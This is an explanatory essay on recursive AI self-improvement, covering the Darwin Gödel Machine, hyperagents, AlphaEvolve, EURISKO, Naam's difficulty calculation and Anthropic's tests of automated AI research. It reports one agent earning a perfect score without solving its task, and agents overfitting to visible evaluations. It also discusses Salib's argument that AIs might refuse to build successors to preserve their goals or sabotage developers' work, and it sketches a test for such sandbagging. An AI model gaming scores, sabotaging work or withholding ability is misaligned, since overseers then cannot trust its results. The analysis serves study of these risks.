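When the original agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose from 20% to 39%. Letting improved agents do the editing raised it about 11 points more, to 50%, and that extra gain is the real evidence of self-improvement. It is probably not just luck, since three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But the SWE-bench comparison seems to rest on one run of each version, because a single run takes about two weeks.

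The archive mattered even more. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that had scored below their parents, and a system that always built on the current top scorer would not have used them.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the evolved scaffolds with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench scaffold solved 59.5% of the tasks, up from 19.0% with the original. On Polyglot the benefit almost disappeared, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet rising from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. The researchers take both results as signs that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot scaffold more likely made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

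The agents could not edit the archive, the rule for choosing parents, the tests or the weights of the underlying model. Zhang and colleagues say that such a system could in principle rewrite its own training scripts, but they left this for future work because training a model takes so much computing power.

Dropping the proof also makes more work for the people responsible. A Gödel machine would produce a proof for every rewrite, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine produces a readable code change and a score, so somebody still has to work out why the change helped.

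### Rewriting the improver

People wrote the instructions that tell a parent agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine how to look for its next improvement, and no agent could change them. This works for coding, where an agent that gets better at its tasks should also get better at editing itself, but getting better at writing poetry would not help an agent edit itself.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction. They put the part that does tasks and the improver into a single program, and let it edit both. They first ran it on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and writing the reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. Then they moved the resulting programs to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

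To measure only skill at improving, the researchers froze each improver and gave it 50 rounds to produce better graders. The best graders reached a median score of 0.630 with the transferred programs and 0.0 with the original program. Transferring only the improver gave 0.620, and transferring only the task-solving part gave 0.100, so nearly all of the benefit came from the improver. The improver's additions to itself included a memory for lessons from earlier rounds and a record of which changes had raised the score.

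Comparing 0.630 with zero exaggerates the gain. The original grader scored zero because it didn't put its answers in the required format, and part of the improvement came from fixing that. When Zhang and colleagues let the improvers keep changing for 200 rounds, programs that started from scratch reached 0.610 and transferred ones reached 0.640, not a significant difference. The transferred skill seems to save time more than it raises the final score.

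In a side experiment, the researchers also let the program rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Starting from random choice, it reached an average score of 0.491 across the first two jobs. Random choice throughout gave 0.428 and a rule designed by people gave 0.532, but none of these differences was statistically significant over five runs. In every run, the program produced variants of the same method, published in 2002, which favours options that have done well but gives a bonus to rarely tried ones. Nobody pointed the AI to this method, so it supplied the idea in the sense that matters here, as an engineer does when remembering a technique from a textbook. But this is weaker evidence of invention than a rule nobody had seen before would be.

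A more direct test is to put an improved AI in charge of making further improvements, and compare it with an AI that people designed. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes such a test with a system called AIDE². In the inner loop, a research agent works on AI research tasks, and in the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold to make it a more efficient researcher. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that the system accepted seven rewrites and that the gains carried over to four benchmarks it had not used.

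The researchers then let the evolved agent run the outer loop. Over three runs, the final grade was 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-designed agent ran it. They call the comparison inconclusive, because random variation in the two loops adds up and more runs would have cost too much. The evolved agent did keep finding improvements that the system accepted, so it can run the outer loop. Three runs are too few to tell whether it does so better than the human-designed agent, but they would probably have revealed a very large advantage.

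One reason may be that an agent can get better at its tasks without getting much better at improving agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, lists several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine. According to Luo and colleagues, its developers found that an agent's own benchmark score only weakly predicts how good its descendants will be, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.44. A score pooled over the agent's descendants predicts this much better, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.78. These results weaken, even for coding tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's underlying assumption that a better coder is a better self-improver.

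### AM and EURISKO

Programs that edit their own methods of discovery have existed for more than forty years, but the early ones stalled. In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, completed AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. It began with about a hundred concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 rules of thumb for creating new concepts and rating how interesting they were. It reached numbers, multiplication and primes, but the concepts it produced after that were less and less interesting.

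Lenat at first thought AM's problem was that it could invent concepts but not rules of thumb, so its old rules suited its new concepts less and less. The rules in his next program, EURISKO, could modify one another, so EURISKO could rewrite the part of itself that made improvements, as hyperagents do. It designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. But Lenat had studied and steered its runs, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win.

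Lenat and John Seely Brown offered a deeper explanation in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp, and made new concepts by altering those programs. Lisp is so close to elementary mathematics that a small alteration often produced another meaningful concept. For example, one program checked whether two lists were equal by comparing them item by item. Without the comparison step, it checked only whether the lists had the same length, which is close to the idea of number.

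As AM moved away from sets, its programs became longer and altering them mostly produced nonsense. The rules of thumb were already long programs, so altering them rarely gave anything useful. Lenat got EURISKO working by devising a notation that split each rule into many small parts, so that small alterations again had a good chance of producing something meaningful. Much of the apparent inventiveness of AM and EURISKO therefore came from notations a person had chosen. EURISKO eventually stopped making progress too, and Lenat turned to building a huge database of common-sense knowledge by hand.

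Language models have largely removed this obstacle because they don't alter code blindly. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, about half of the children could still edit code after their parents had rewritten them, even though they were much longer programs than AM's. But the new systems also level off. Progress in the hyperagent experiments stopped within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks and tests never changed. A frozen language model may also supply good first steps but too few later ones, as Lisp did for AM.

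### Changing training and architecture

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, comes closer to changing a successor. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator, which is a program that scores code. Language models then propose edits. The system runs and scores each edited program and adds the best correct ones to a database, from which it draws material for the next edits. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, it improves the code that the programmer supplies and does not change its own scaffold.

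One of those programs helps train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and a low-level program called a kernel splits each multiplication into pieces that suit the chip. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports that the system found a way to split the multiplications that made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

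An AI had therefore sped up the training of its own successors, which is the basic step in stories about self-improving AI. The step was small because a faster kernel computes the same products, so the successor has the same design and only takes less time to train. People also chose the kernel as the target and wrote the evaluator. The sixty-line change, by contrast, would alter what the model learns.

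AlphaEvolve's output is readable partly because the system edits ordinary source code, starting from a program that a person wrote. Google also wanted readable output for practical reasons. For a related task, assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, the company could have trained a neural network. It preferred a short program from AlphaEvolve because engineers could interpret it, debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it more easily. AI-made designs won't automatically be readable, and a team that cared only about the score could do without readability.

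Some 2026 systems change how models learn, and the clearest published cases so far involve robots. Luo and colleagues describe ENPIRE, in which coding agents revise the code that trains a robot's controller, try the result on real robots and decide whether to keep it. The agents cannot modify the parts that ensure safety, reset the scene and check success, which people helped build. In RoboCoach, a coding agent changes a controller's architecture, training data and training procedure together, with advice from a second agent that watches videos of the robot. Averaged over seven language models, the resulting controllers succeeded on 73% of attempts at 32 simulated tasks, compared with 60% for expert-written code. On four real tasks, they succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 51% for matched human designs.

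RoboCoach reaches the bottom row of the table because an AI alters a network's architecture and beats human experts. But the AI does not redesign itself. The coding agent is a large language model, and it redesigns a much smaller robot controller that will never take over the agent's job. The result makes it more plausible that AI could redesign language models in the same way, but does not prove it, because each experiment with a controller is far cheaper than one with a leading language model.

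### Where the judgement goes wrong

The word "architecture" causes much of the confusion. People who train models use it to mean the layers of a network and the connections between them, while people who build agents often mean the arrangement of prompts, tools and calls to a model. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, for example, describes changes to an agent's "effective architecture" while the model stays frozen. A simple check is whether the change requires training new weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best scaffold worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet without further training, so it was not a new architecture in the first sense.

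Even when an AI designs a real network architecture, it may be for a different system. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a run in which AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 architectures for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. Gemini's own architecture did not change. The distinction matters in practice because a scaffold can lose its value when a better model arrives. Zhang and colleagues concede that newer models already manage with simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks.

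Gains may also appear only on the test used to produce them. In RLE-Bench, a benchmark for agents that do robot-learning research, coding agents could check their progress on one set of evaluations but were not told that the conditions would later change. Luo and colleagues report that the agents improved on the evaluations they could see but lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 under the hidden conditions. The probe researchers had a milder version of this problem when results on fresh data lagged behind the score that AlphaEvolve was raising. They had to find out why before a larger run was worth the money. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent earned a perfect score without solving the problem that the score was supposed to measure.

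Picking the version with the best score tends to inflate that score, even when no agent cheats. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, a 2025 system, went from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench tasks in one run of fifteen rounds. The run used the same benchmarks to select the best version and to report its result, so the final figure probably includes some luck. A sound test uses tasks that the system could never query and that nobody used to pick the winner. Even this test becomes less reliable if people consult it often enough, because they end up selecting versions that do well on it.

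The hardest mistake to spot is overlooking the human choices built into the objective. AlphaEvolve needs a precise statement of the goal, and writing one can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical research and spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. The log of the successful run would leave out those months of human work, so the AI would appear to have found the answer by itself.

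Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of help in their hyperagent experiments. When they ran the original Darwin Gödel Machine on predicting which papers conferences would accept, its median score was 0.0. After they rewrote its fixed instructions to suit the task, the score was 0.590. Someone who heard only about the second result would credit the system with an ability that depended on a person's editing. To catch this, a team has to log everything people do before and during the final run, including the runs they abandon and the tests they revise.

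A laboratory could test whether its AI can redesign itself by temporarily taking people out of the process. The engineers from the sixty-line example would fix a test, a computing budget and safety limits in advance. For several rounds, their AI would propose changes to the training code, run the experiments, adopt the successful changes and train a small successor, which would then take over the work. In a parallel run, the original AI would do the same job with the same budget but never hand over to a successor. Luo and colleagues call for a comparison of this kind in robotics, where they found no study that had run one.

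At the end, the engineers would test both sets of models on tasks that neither AI had seen. If progress stopped soon after people stepped back, people were still supplying something essential. If both sets kept improving at the same rate, the AI can produce better successors, but those successors are no better at making further improvements. A widening lead for the AI that hands over would be the first clear sign of self-improvement that builds on itself. This result would apply only to small models, so the engineers would still have to test whether the changes work at full size.

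## Whether an AI must understand itself before it can redesign itself

If an AI must understand its own design before it can redesign itself, a design too complex for people may also be too complex for an AI of roughly human ability. Redesign would then have to wait for an AI that understands more than people do, and people would probably stop understanding AI designs before then. If an AI can instead redesign itself by searching for changes and testing them, it could begin while engineers can still explain its written design.

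As before, understanding a design means being able to explain it, predict how changes will affect it, and repair it. An AI might understand its training code but not its weights, and writers on the subject often don't say which they mean.

### Seed AI and its source code

In his early description of seed AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that such a system "can understand and rewrite its own source code", according to Foresight Institute's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a Published*. Including self-understanding makes sense for a program whose abilities lie in code that programmers wrote line by line. If the program edited that code without understanding it, nearly every edit would break something, roughly as happened to AM once its programs grew long.

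A program seems to need less understanding of itself if it can test its edits. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguished two ways for a system to find improvements. It could search for a program that it can prove is better, much as a Gödel machine does, but this takes far too much computing. Or it could have enough scientific skill to engineer a replacement and test it. Yampolskiy considered it an open question whether any system can intentionally invent a more capable one.

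An AI that redesigns itself by engineering and testing changes must understand enough to propose changes worth trying. How much it must understand depends on how much time and compute each test takes. Suppose an AI has 1,000 ideas for changing its training code, and ten of them would work. With no understanding of the code, it needs about 100 tests for each success. If it understands the code well enough to discard 900 of the bad ideas before testing, it needs only about ten. The AI can run the extra 90 tests if each takes a few minutes, as with many scaffold edits, but not if each is a training run that takes weeks on thousands of chips.

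### Von Neumann's critical size

The idea of a complexity barrier for machines goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who lectured in 1949 on machines that build other machines. In von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), a machine's complexity means the difficulty of what it can do, not the number of its parts. He admitted that this idea was vague and unscientific, but he used it to state a puzzle. A machine tool makes things much simpler than itself, yet living organisms have produced descendants more complex than their ancestors.

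In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines. Above that size, with the right arrangement, each machine can build one more complex and capable than itself, and the process can become "explosive".

He also worked out how a machine could get past the barrier. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, describes the design. A tape holds a description of a machine, and a building unit follows the description to build it. A copying unit then copies the tape without interpreting it, and a control unit coordinates both units. If the tape describes the builder itself, the result is a second builder with its own tape. A change to the tape produces a changed descendant, which may be able to do more than its parent.

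Von Neumann's machine follows the instructions on its tape to build a new machine, and it copies the tape without interpreting it. Without this kind of copying, self-reproduction would seem impossible, because a complete set of instructions for building the machine would have to include instructions for making the instructions, and so on forever.

No part of this machine has to know why its design works. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* interprets the critical size as the minimum complexity for evolution by natural selection, and evolution produced human brains without understanding anything. A more recent paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, is also about building rather than understanding. It proves that in most cases descendants are less able to reproduce than their parents, and that there is a threshold for avoiding this decline.

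Yampolskiy uses the term "complexity barrier" for the different problem of whether a system can understand itself. A squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, and perhaps every mind is too complex to understand itself. He adds that a system might at first be able to analyse itself completely but lose this ability as each improvement makes it more complex. People are a discouraging example, because they can read their own DNA but cannot explain how it produces their intelligence.

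That may well be true of complete self-analysis. But farmers bred better crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes, by planting seeds from the best plants and seeing what grew. This was slow, and understanding genetics later made it faster.

### Whether a mind can hold a full description of itself

A more precise counterpart to the squirrel example is an AI that uses all 100 gigabytes of its computer's memory. A full record of its current state also takes up 100 gigabytes, which leaves no room for thinking about the record. A second drive doesn't seem to help, because anything the AI writes there becomes part of the system it has to describe. Yampolskiy concludes that the AI faces an endless series of models of itself.

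The argument does show that a system cannot keep a complete, up-to-date model of everything it is doing, including the modelling. But an AI that redesigns itself does not need one. It can study and improve its design one part at a time. It can keep the full design in external storage and open one file at a time, as programmers do. The design of its successor does not have to describe the notes the AI made while working on it.

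Several copies of the AI could also divide the work. Like the programmers of a large operating system, they could together understand a design that no single copy could hold in memory.

An AI can also make itself faster by designing a better chip, without learning anything about how its own mind works. Yampolskiy accepts that better hardware would speed up such a system, but he does not count buying more of the same memory as recursive self-improvement. The system would have to engineer a better kind of memory. Generative self-modification likewise requires a new design.

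Defenders of the self-understanding requirement can reasonably object that the parts may interact too tightly for the part-by-part approach to work. Suppose the sixty-line change to the training code helps only if the engineers also halve the step size, which limits how much each example can alter the weights. Either change alone makes the model worse, so an AI that tests one change at a time will reject both and never find the improvement.

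Testing combinations of changes can show how they affect one another, but the number of tests grows quickly. With 20 possible changes, an AI needs 20 tests to try each one alone, 190 to try every pair and more than a million to try every combination. Someone who understands how the changes affect one another can test the promising pairs first.

The objection that an AI must understand itself before it can redesign itself is strong against an AI that tries to edit its weights directly, and weaker against one that edits its training code. Many changes to training code seem to be useful on their own, since Genewein and colleagues found that most past gains in training efficiency came from many small changes. Where changes do interact, a search can keep some versions that score badly and build on them, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. The parts of a trained network are much harder to separate.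 Even after Bushnaq and colleagues split a small model's weights into simple components, some combinations of supposedly unnecessary components could break the model.

Testing has its own limits. Yampolskiy notes that a change usually makes a system better at some things and worse at others, so somebody has to decide which things matter. He also worries that errors too small for any test to catch could accumulate over many versions until the system fails or misjudges its successors. An AI that understood its design could find such errors by reading the code, instead of noticing them only when a test score fell.

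### Naam's calculation

Even an AI that could redesign itself might find each improvement harder than the last. In February 2014 the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued that this would prevent a rapid intelligence explosion. Gwern quotes Naam's central calculation in *Complexity no Bar to AI*: if the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design only an AI 70% as intelligent as itself.

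Let x be the designer's intelligence and y the intelligence of the AI it designs. Naam's figure follows if

y² = c × x

where c is a constant that represents a fixed amount of time and computing. Set the team's intelligence at 1 and c at 1. An AI with an intelligence of 2 can then design one with an intelligence of √2, or about 1.41. This is 41% better than the team but only about 70% as good as the designer.

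The calculation is inconsistent. If c is 1, a team with an intelligence of 1 can build only an AI with an intelligence of 1, but in Naam's example the team has already built one with an intelligence of 2. That requires c to be 4. The AI can then build a successor with an intelligence of √8, or about 2.83, which is more intelligent than itself.

In a follow-up post, Naam did assume that a designer with an intelligence of 1 can create an AI with an intelligence of 2. He reported charts by a reader, Paul Baumbart, in which growth leveled off under almost every assumption that difficulty rises faster than linearly. The table shows three cases calculated with the formula above, using different powers of y and adjusting c so that the team can always build the first AI.

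| How difficulty grows | Intelligence of the first four AIs (team = 1) | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to intelligence | 2, 4, 8, 16 | None |
| As the square | 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 | 4 |
| As the cube | 2, 2.52, 2.72, 2.79 | 2.83 |

Naam's main conclusion therefore still holds after the correction. With squared difficulty, the gains shrink from 41% to 19% to 9%, and no AI in the series is more than four times as intelligent as the original team. But the AI still produces several better successors, which is enough to show that it can redesign itself, even if the improvement soon becomes too small to matter.

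The result assumes that intelligence is a single quantity, that design ability is proportional to it, that every designer has the same time and computing power, and that each one starts from scratch. The square comes from an analogy with computational chemistry, where even the fastest methods take time that grows as the square of the problem's size. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for designing minds. In *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, a reply to Naam, Hertling (2014) compared the whole question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations from quantities that nobody knows precisely.

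Gwern raises several objections to the calculation. The simplest is that an AI can copy itself, so it never has to accept a successor that is only 70% as intelligent. A copy is just as intelligent as the original and takes almost no resources to make.

Gwern also objects that computing power is not fixed. With squared difficulty, an AI at the limit of 4 could reach 8 if it put in four times as much effort as the original team. Going from 8 to 16 would take eight times the original effort. Each doubling takes twice as much effort as the one before, but the AI can keep improving without limit as long as it can get more computing power.

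Naam said that his imagined AI falls short of "escape velocity", meaning that its improvements do not keep producing further improvements indefinitely. Gwern answers that Good's argument requires only that the improvements pass human level, even if they later stop. A modest advantage can also be decisive when it applies repeatedly. By Gwern's estimate, the best chess program of 2016 would win about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, but about 99.8% of five-game matches.

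A problem's theoretical difficulty doesn't show how hard it is in practice. One of Naam's examples of exponential difficulty is finding the shortest route through many cities. Yet by 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. They did so by accepting a very good answer instead of a perfect one. An AI that improves itself doesn't need the best possible design either.

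The assumption that each designer starts from scratch matters as much as any of these. Suppose instead that each AI builds on its predecessors' work, so that only their total effort has to equal the square of the intelligence reached. Getting from 10 to 11 then takes 21 units of effort (121 minus 100), which is about two months' work for an AI that supplies ten units a month. Getting from 100 to 101 takes 201 units, but an AI ten times as capable supplies 100 a month, so it also needs about two months. Intelligence therefore grows at a steady rate instead of levelling off or exploding.

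Recent models include this kind of accumulation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from a standard equation for how fast an AI's capability, A, grows:

rate of growth of A = k × Aʳ

Here k is a constant, and r measures how strongly a more capable AI speeds up further progress. The steady growth in the last example is the case r = 0. When r is between 0 and 1, growth accelerates but is slower than exponential, and when r is 1, it is exponential. When r is above 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date, which researchers take to mean that the equation stops being realistic shortly before then.

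In one common version, r = 1 + λ − β, where λ is how much extra research labour speeds up progress and β is how quickly good ideas become harder to find. An explosion then requires the speed-up from extra AI labour to outweigh the growing difficulty (λ > β). Naam's calculation also weighs the designer's growing ability against the growing difficulty, but it makes each designer start from scratch. The paper adds a condition missing from his model, that capability can shoot up to infinity only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. That is hard to imagine while testing a successor means training it for weeks.

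### The argument from program length

Another argument is meant to show that no program can create a more intelligent one. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a program is the length of the shortest program that does the same thing. If an AI can write its successor, the AI plus a short instruction to run whatever it writes already does everything the successor does. So the successor's complexity can exceed the AI's by only a small amount. Yampolskiy describes a related result by Matt Mahoney, in which the complexity a self-improving program can gain grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rewrites.

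The mathematics is sound, but program length is a poor measure of ability. Two copies of the same training code, one set to run for an hour and the other for three months, may differ by only a few characters but produce very different models. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run, so a successor that finds the same answers a thousand times faster would not count as an improvement. A real AI can also collect data and run experiments, which add information that was not in its original code.

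Yampolskiy sketches a similar proof by contradiction. If a program cannot solve a problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along. By the same reasoning, anyone who learns to play the piano could already play it before learning. The argument is right that an AI cannot discover facts about the world just by rewriting itself and will have to keep running experiments.

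### Opaque weights and readable training code

Early writers on seed AI expected an AI's mind to be in its source code. In a modern system, the source code describes how to train the mind, and most of what it has learned is in the weights. An AI can read its training code if its developers provide it, but it has no special access to its weights, which are opaque to it as they are to people. Lindsey and colleagues found, for example, that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong account of how it had added two numbers.

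An AI could study its weights with the tools that interpretability researchers use, but it would run into the same difficulties they do. If an AI had to understand its weights before it could redesign itself, self-redesign would probably be a long way off.

An AI does not have to understand itself before it can redesign itself, because it can change the training code and let training produce new weights. The engineers in the sixty-line example do this whenever they try out an idea, and they measure how the new model performs without reading billions of numbers. People have improved language models this way for years while understanding very little of what the weights do, which is the best evidence that redesign does not require that understanding. An AI with the same skills could do it too.

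AI has already contributed to AI research without understanding itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists a 2016 system that found better ways to adjust weights during training and a 2022 system that found a faster way to multiply matrices. In both cases, people or programs could check the result without knowing how the AI had found it.

Self-understanding might come later, as a result of redesign. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes two ways AI might become free to change itself. AIs might become intelligent enough to understand and edit their own weights, or an AI with opaque weights might design a much more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. In the second case, the original AI would not need to understand itself first. Its successor might also be easier for people to understand, although this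 is not guaranteed.

Understanding the training code is still valuable. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and an AI that can explain why the change works is more likely to predict correctly whether it will help at full size. An AI without that understanding would need more large training runs, and a laboratory can afford only a few. For leading models, poor understanding could therefore delay self-modification for a long time without making it impossible.

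The two thresholds are therefore fairly loosely linked. If neither people nor AI can understand a design, improving it will be slower, but an AI can still test changes to it. And an AI that is good enough at proposing and testing changes can start to redesign itself while its training code is still readable.

### An AI that could improve itself but declines

An AI able to redesign itself might still not do it. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that it would often have good reasons to refuse. He starts from the worry that people cannot be sure a more capable AI will share their goals. An AI that builds a more capable AI faces the same problem. When Salib writes of what an AI wants or fears, he means only that a capable system pursuing goals would act as if it had such feelings.

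He imagines an AI, AI1, that people trained to make paper clips, and a more capable successor, AI2. AI1 could give AI2 a copy of its *objective function*, the formula that scored AI1 during training. If the formula rewards each system only for the paper clips it makes itself, AI1 then faces a stronger competitor for metal.

AI1 could try to avoid this by training AI2 on the same score, so that the two succeed or fail together, or by retraining itself and so becoming AI2. Salib thinks this fails too, because training does not reliably teach a system to care about its score. AI1 may have learned to value bending metal into paper clips, since that was how it earned rewards. AI2 might discover that casting paper clips is more efficient and learn to value casting instead. AI2 would then earn a better score than AI1, but the result would be disastrous for AI1's own goal of bending metal.

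Researchers have seen this kind of mismatch on a small scale. They trained an AI in a simulated world by rewarding it for opening locked chests with keys. There were always more chests than keys, so every key was worth collecting. When they moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

An AI that redesigns itself can read its objective function and copy it exactly, but its learned goals are spread across its weights. It could pass those goals on reliably only if it could interpret the weights. An AI may therefore need to understand itself to build a successor that keeps its goals, even if it can build a more capable one without that understanding.

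Salib then asks in what order an AI would gain three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and giving a successor the right goals. He thinks recognising the risk is the easiest, since most people can follow the argument but very few can advance AI research. Giving a successor the right goals seems the hardest, since nobody has managed it. If AI gains the abilities in order of difficulty, it will see the danger before it can improve itself and will hold back until it can control the result. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at around human ability, at least if the AI systems have any influence over it.

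One weakness of Salib's argument is that AI systems may have little say in whether they help build their successors. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that leading AI companies talk about using AI for more and more of that work. A model that does the work because engineers asked it to does not need a reason of its own. Salib explicitly excludes from his argument AI tools that people use to improve AI and that have no awareness of their own goals. His argument could therefore be right about independent agents and still not slow down a laboratory.

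An AI might also choose improvements that carry little risk to its goals, such as a faster chip or a better search tool. Salib replies that a mind running much faster might develop different priorities, and that building chips would require large projects that people could notice. This reply seems less convincing for modest changes. For example, adding a file-editing tool to the scaffold doesn't change the weights, and the AI can remove the tool if something goes wrong.

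Refusing may not protect the AI's goals either. Salib observes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. An AI that expects its developers to replace it anyway might prefer a successor it helped design, even if it can't be sure of the successor's goals. Some AI systems may also have no strong tendency to preserve their goals. If developers keep the models that cooperate and retrain those that refuse, cooperative models will do most of the research.

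Salib considers the possibility that AI systems would go beyond refusing and sabotage their developers' work by adding bugs to code, corrupting data or producing misleading results. This would make it harder to tell whether an AI has crossed the self-modification threshold, which depends on what it can do. A laboratory that asks its AI to improve the training code and gets poor results cannot tell from those results alone whether the AI could not do better or held back.

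Engineers can investigate whether an AI is withholding its research ability by asking it, in separate tasks, to improve two small models of the same size, one that will never replace it and one that will take over its work. If the AI does well on the first task and repeatedly does badly on the second, it probably has the ability and is not using it.

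## How to estimate which threshold comes first

Which threshold comes first depends on what people fail to understand and which part of itself the AI redesigns. The table lists three meanings of each threshold and, for every pair, either gives the order or marks it as open.

| What people do not understand | The AI edits its scaffold | The AI changes training code, with human approval | The AI builds and adopts a successor alone |
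|---|---|---|---|
| **The weights** | People lacked understanding first. Weights were opaque years before AI systems began to edit their own scaffolds. | People lacked understanding first, for the same reason. | People lacked understanding first. Weights are opaque today, and no AI can yet build a successor alone. |
| **The written design** | Redesign came first. In 2025 the Darwin Gödel Machine edited its scaffold in code that people could read and test. | Redesign probably came first. In 2025 AlphaEvolve sped up code that trains Gemini, and engineers could read the result. | Open. No AI can do this yet, and nobody has shown that a team no longer understands its design. |
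| **The search that found the design** | Redesign came first. People wrote the search and could explain its steps. | Redesign probably came first. People wrote AlphaEvolve's search too. | Open. People still write the search procedures, but models have begun to choose the experiments. |

The whole top row has the same answer because people have never understood the weights of a large model.

The middle row is less certain, because no AI company seems to have published tests of whether its engineers still understand their training code. The order in the first two cells is still fairly certain. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged, so people had written nearly all of the company's code a few months before AI systems began to edit scaffolds and speed up training. If engineers no longer understood that code by then, AI was not the cause.

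The open cell in the middle row compares the understanding and self-modification thresholds as defined earlier. The open cell below it could turn out differently, because a laboratory could stop understanding how its AI searches while still understanding every design the search finds. When a model picks the next experiment, its choice becomes part of the search, and the reasons for that choice lie in the model's weights.

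Filling in the open cells requires knowing how soon an AI will be able to build a successor alone and how soon people will stop understanding the written design. Nearly all the published evidence is about the first question.

### How much of AI development AI already does

Anthropic divides building a model into engineering, such as writing code and running the training, and research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting their results. It reports that Claude now matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps when it has to choose the goal.

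Anthropic gives every new model the same test. Claude receives the training code for a small AI model and has to cut its running time as far as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original tests for correctness. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) lists the later results: 16.5 times in November 2025, 30 times in February 2026 and 52 times in April, with Claude Mythos Preview. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

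Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and it considers the comparison between models more informative. The 52-fold figure is therefore not a reason to expect that Claude itself could be trained 52 times as fast. The task also only requires Claude to get the same result sooner, as with AlphaEvolve's faster kernel.

In April 2026, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to work on a more open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method is scored by how much it closes the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80, a method that got the strong model to 70 would close half the gap.

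Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They worked 800 hours in total, compared with about 80 for two people working normal hours for a week.

The agents therefore supplied ideas, the part of self-modification that skeptics most often doubt. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This matters because a successor to a leading model would be production-scale. An AI that can find improvements only at small scale still needs someone to work out which ones will also work in larger models.

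Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%.

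These moments favor the AI, because the researcher had gone wrong in every one of them. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At those rates, Claude would have the better suggestion half the time only if the researcher went wrong in about two-thirds of decisions. Most researchers presumably go wrong less often. The rise from 51% to 64% in about five months is still a real improvement, since both models faced the same moments.

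PostTrainBench, which Clark describes, tests something closer to building a successor. An AI agent receives a small language model that has only been through pre-training, and has to post-train it to do as well as possible on a benchmark. The human baseline is strong, because it consists of the post-trained versions released by the companies that made the models. In April 2026 the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the human versions. So AI could do part of the job alone on small models, with scores about half as high as the experts'.

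### Choosing experiments

*Research taste* is the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Anthropic says people have an advantage in taste and judgment for now. If that advantage lasts, an AI could do all the coding and still not cross the self-modification threshold.

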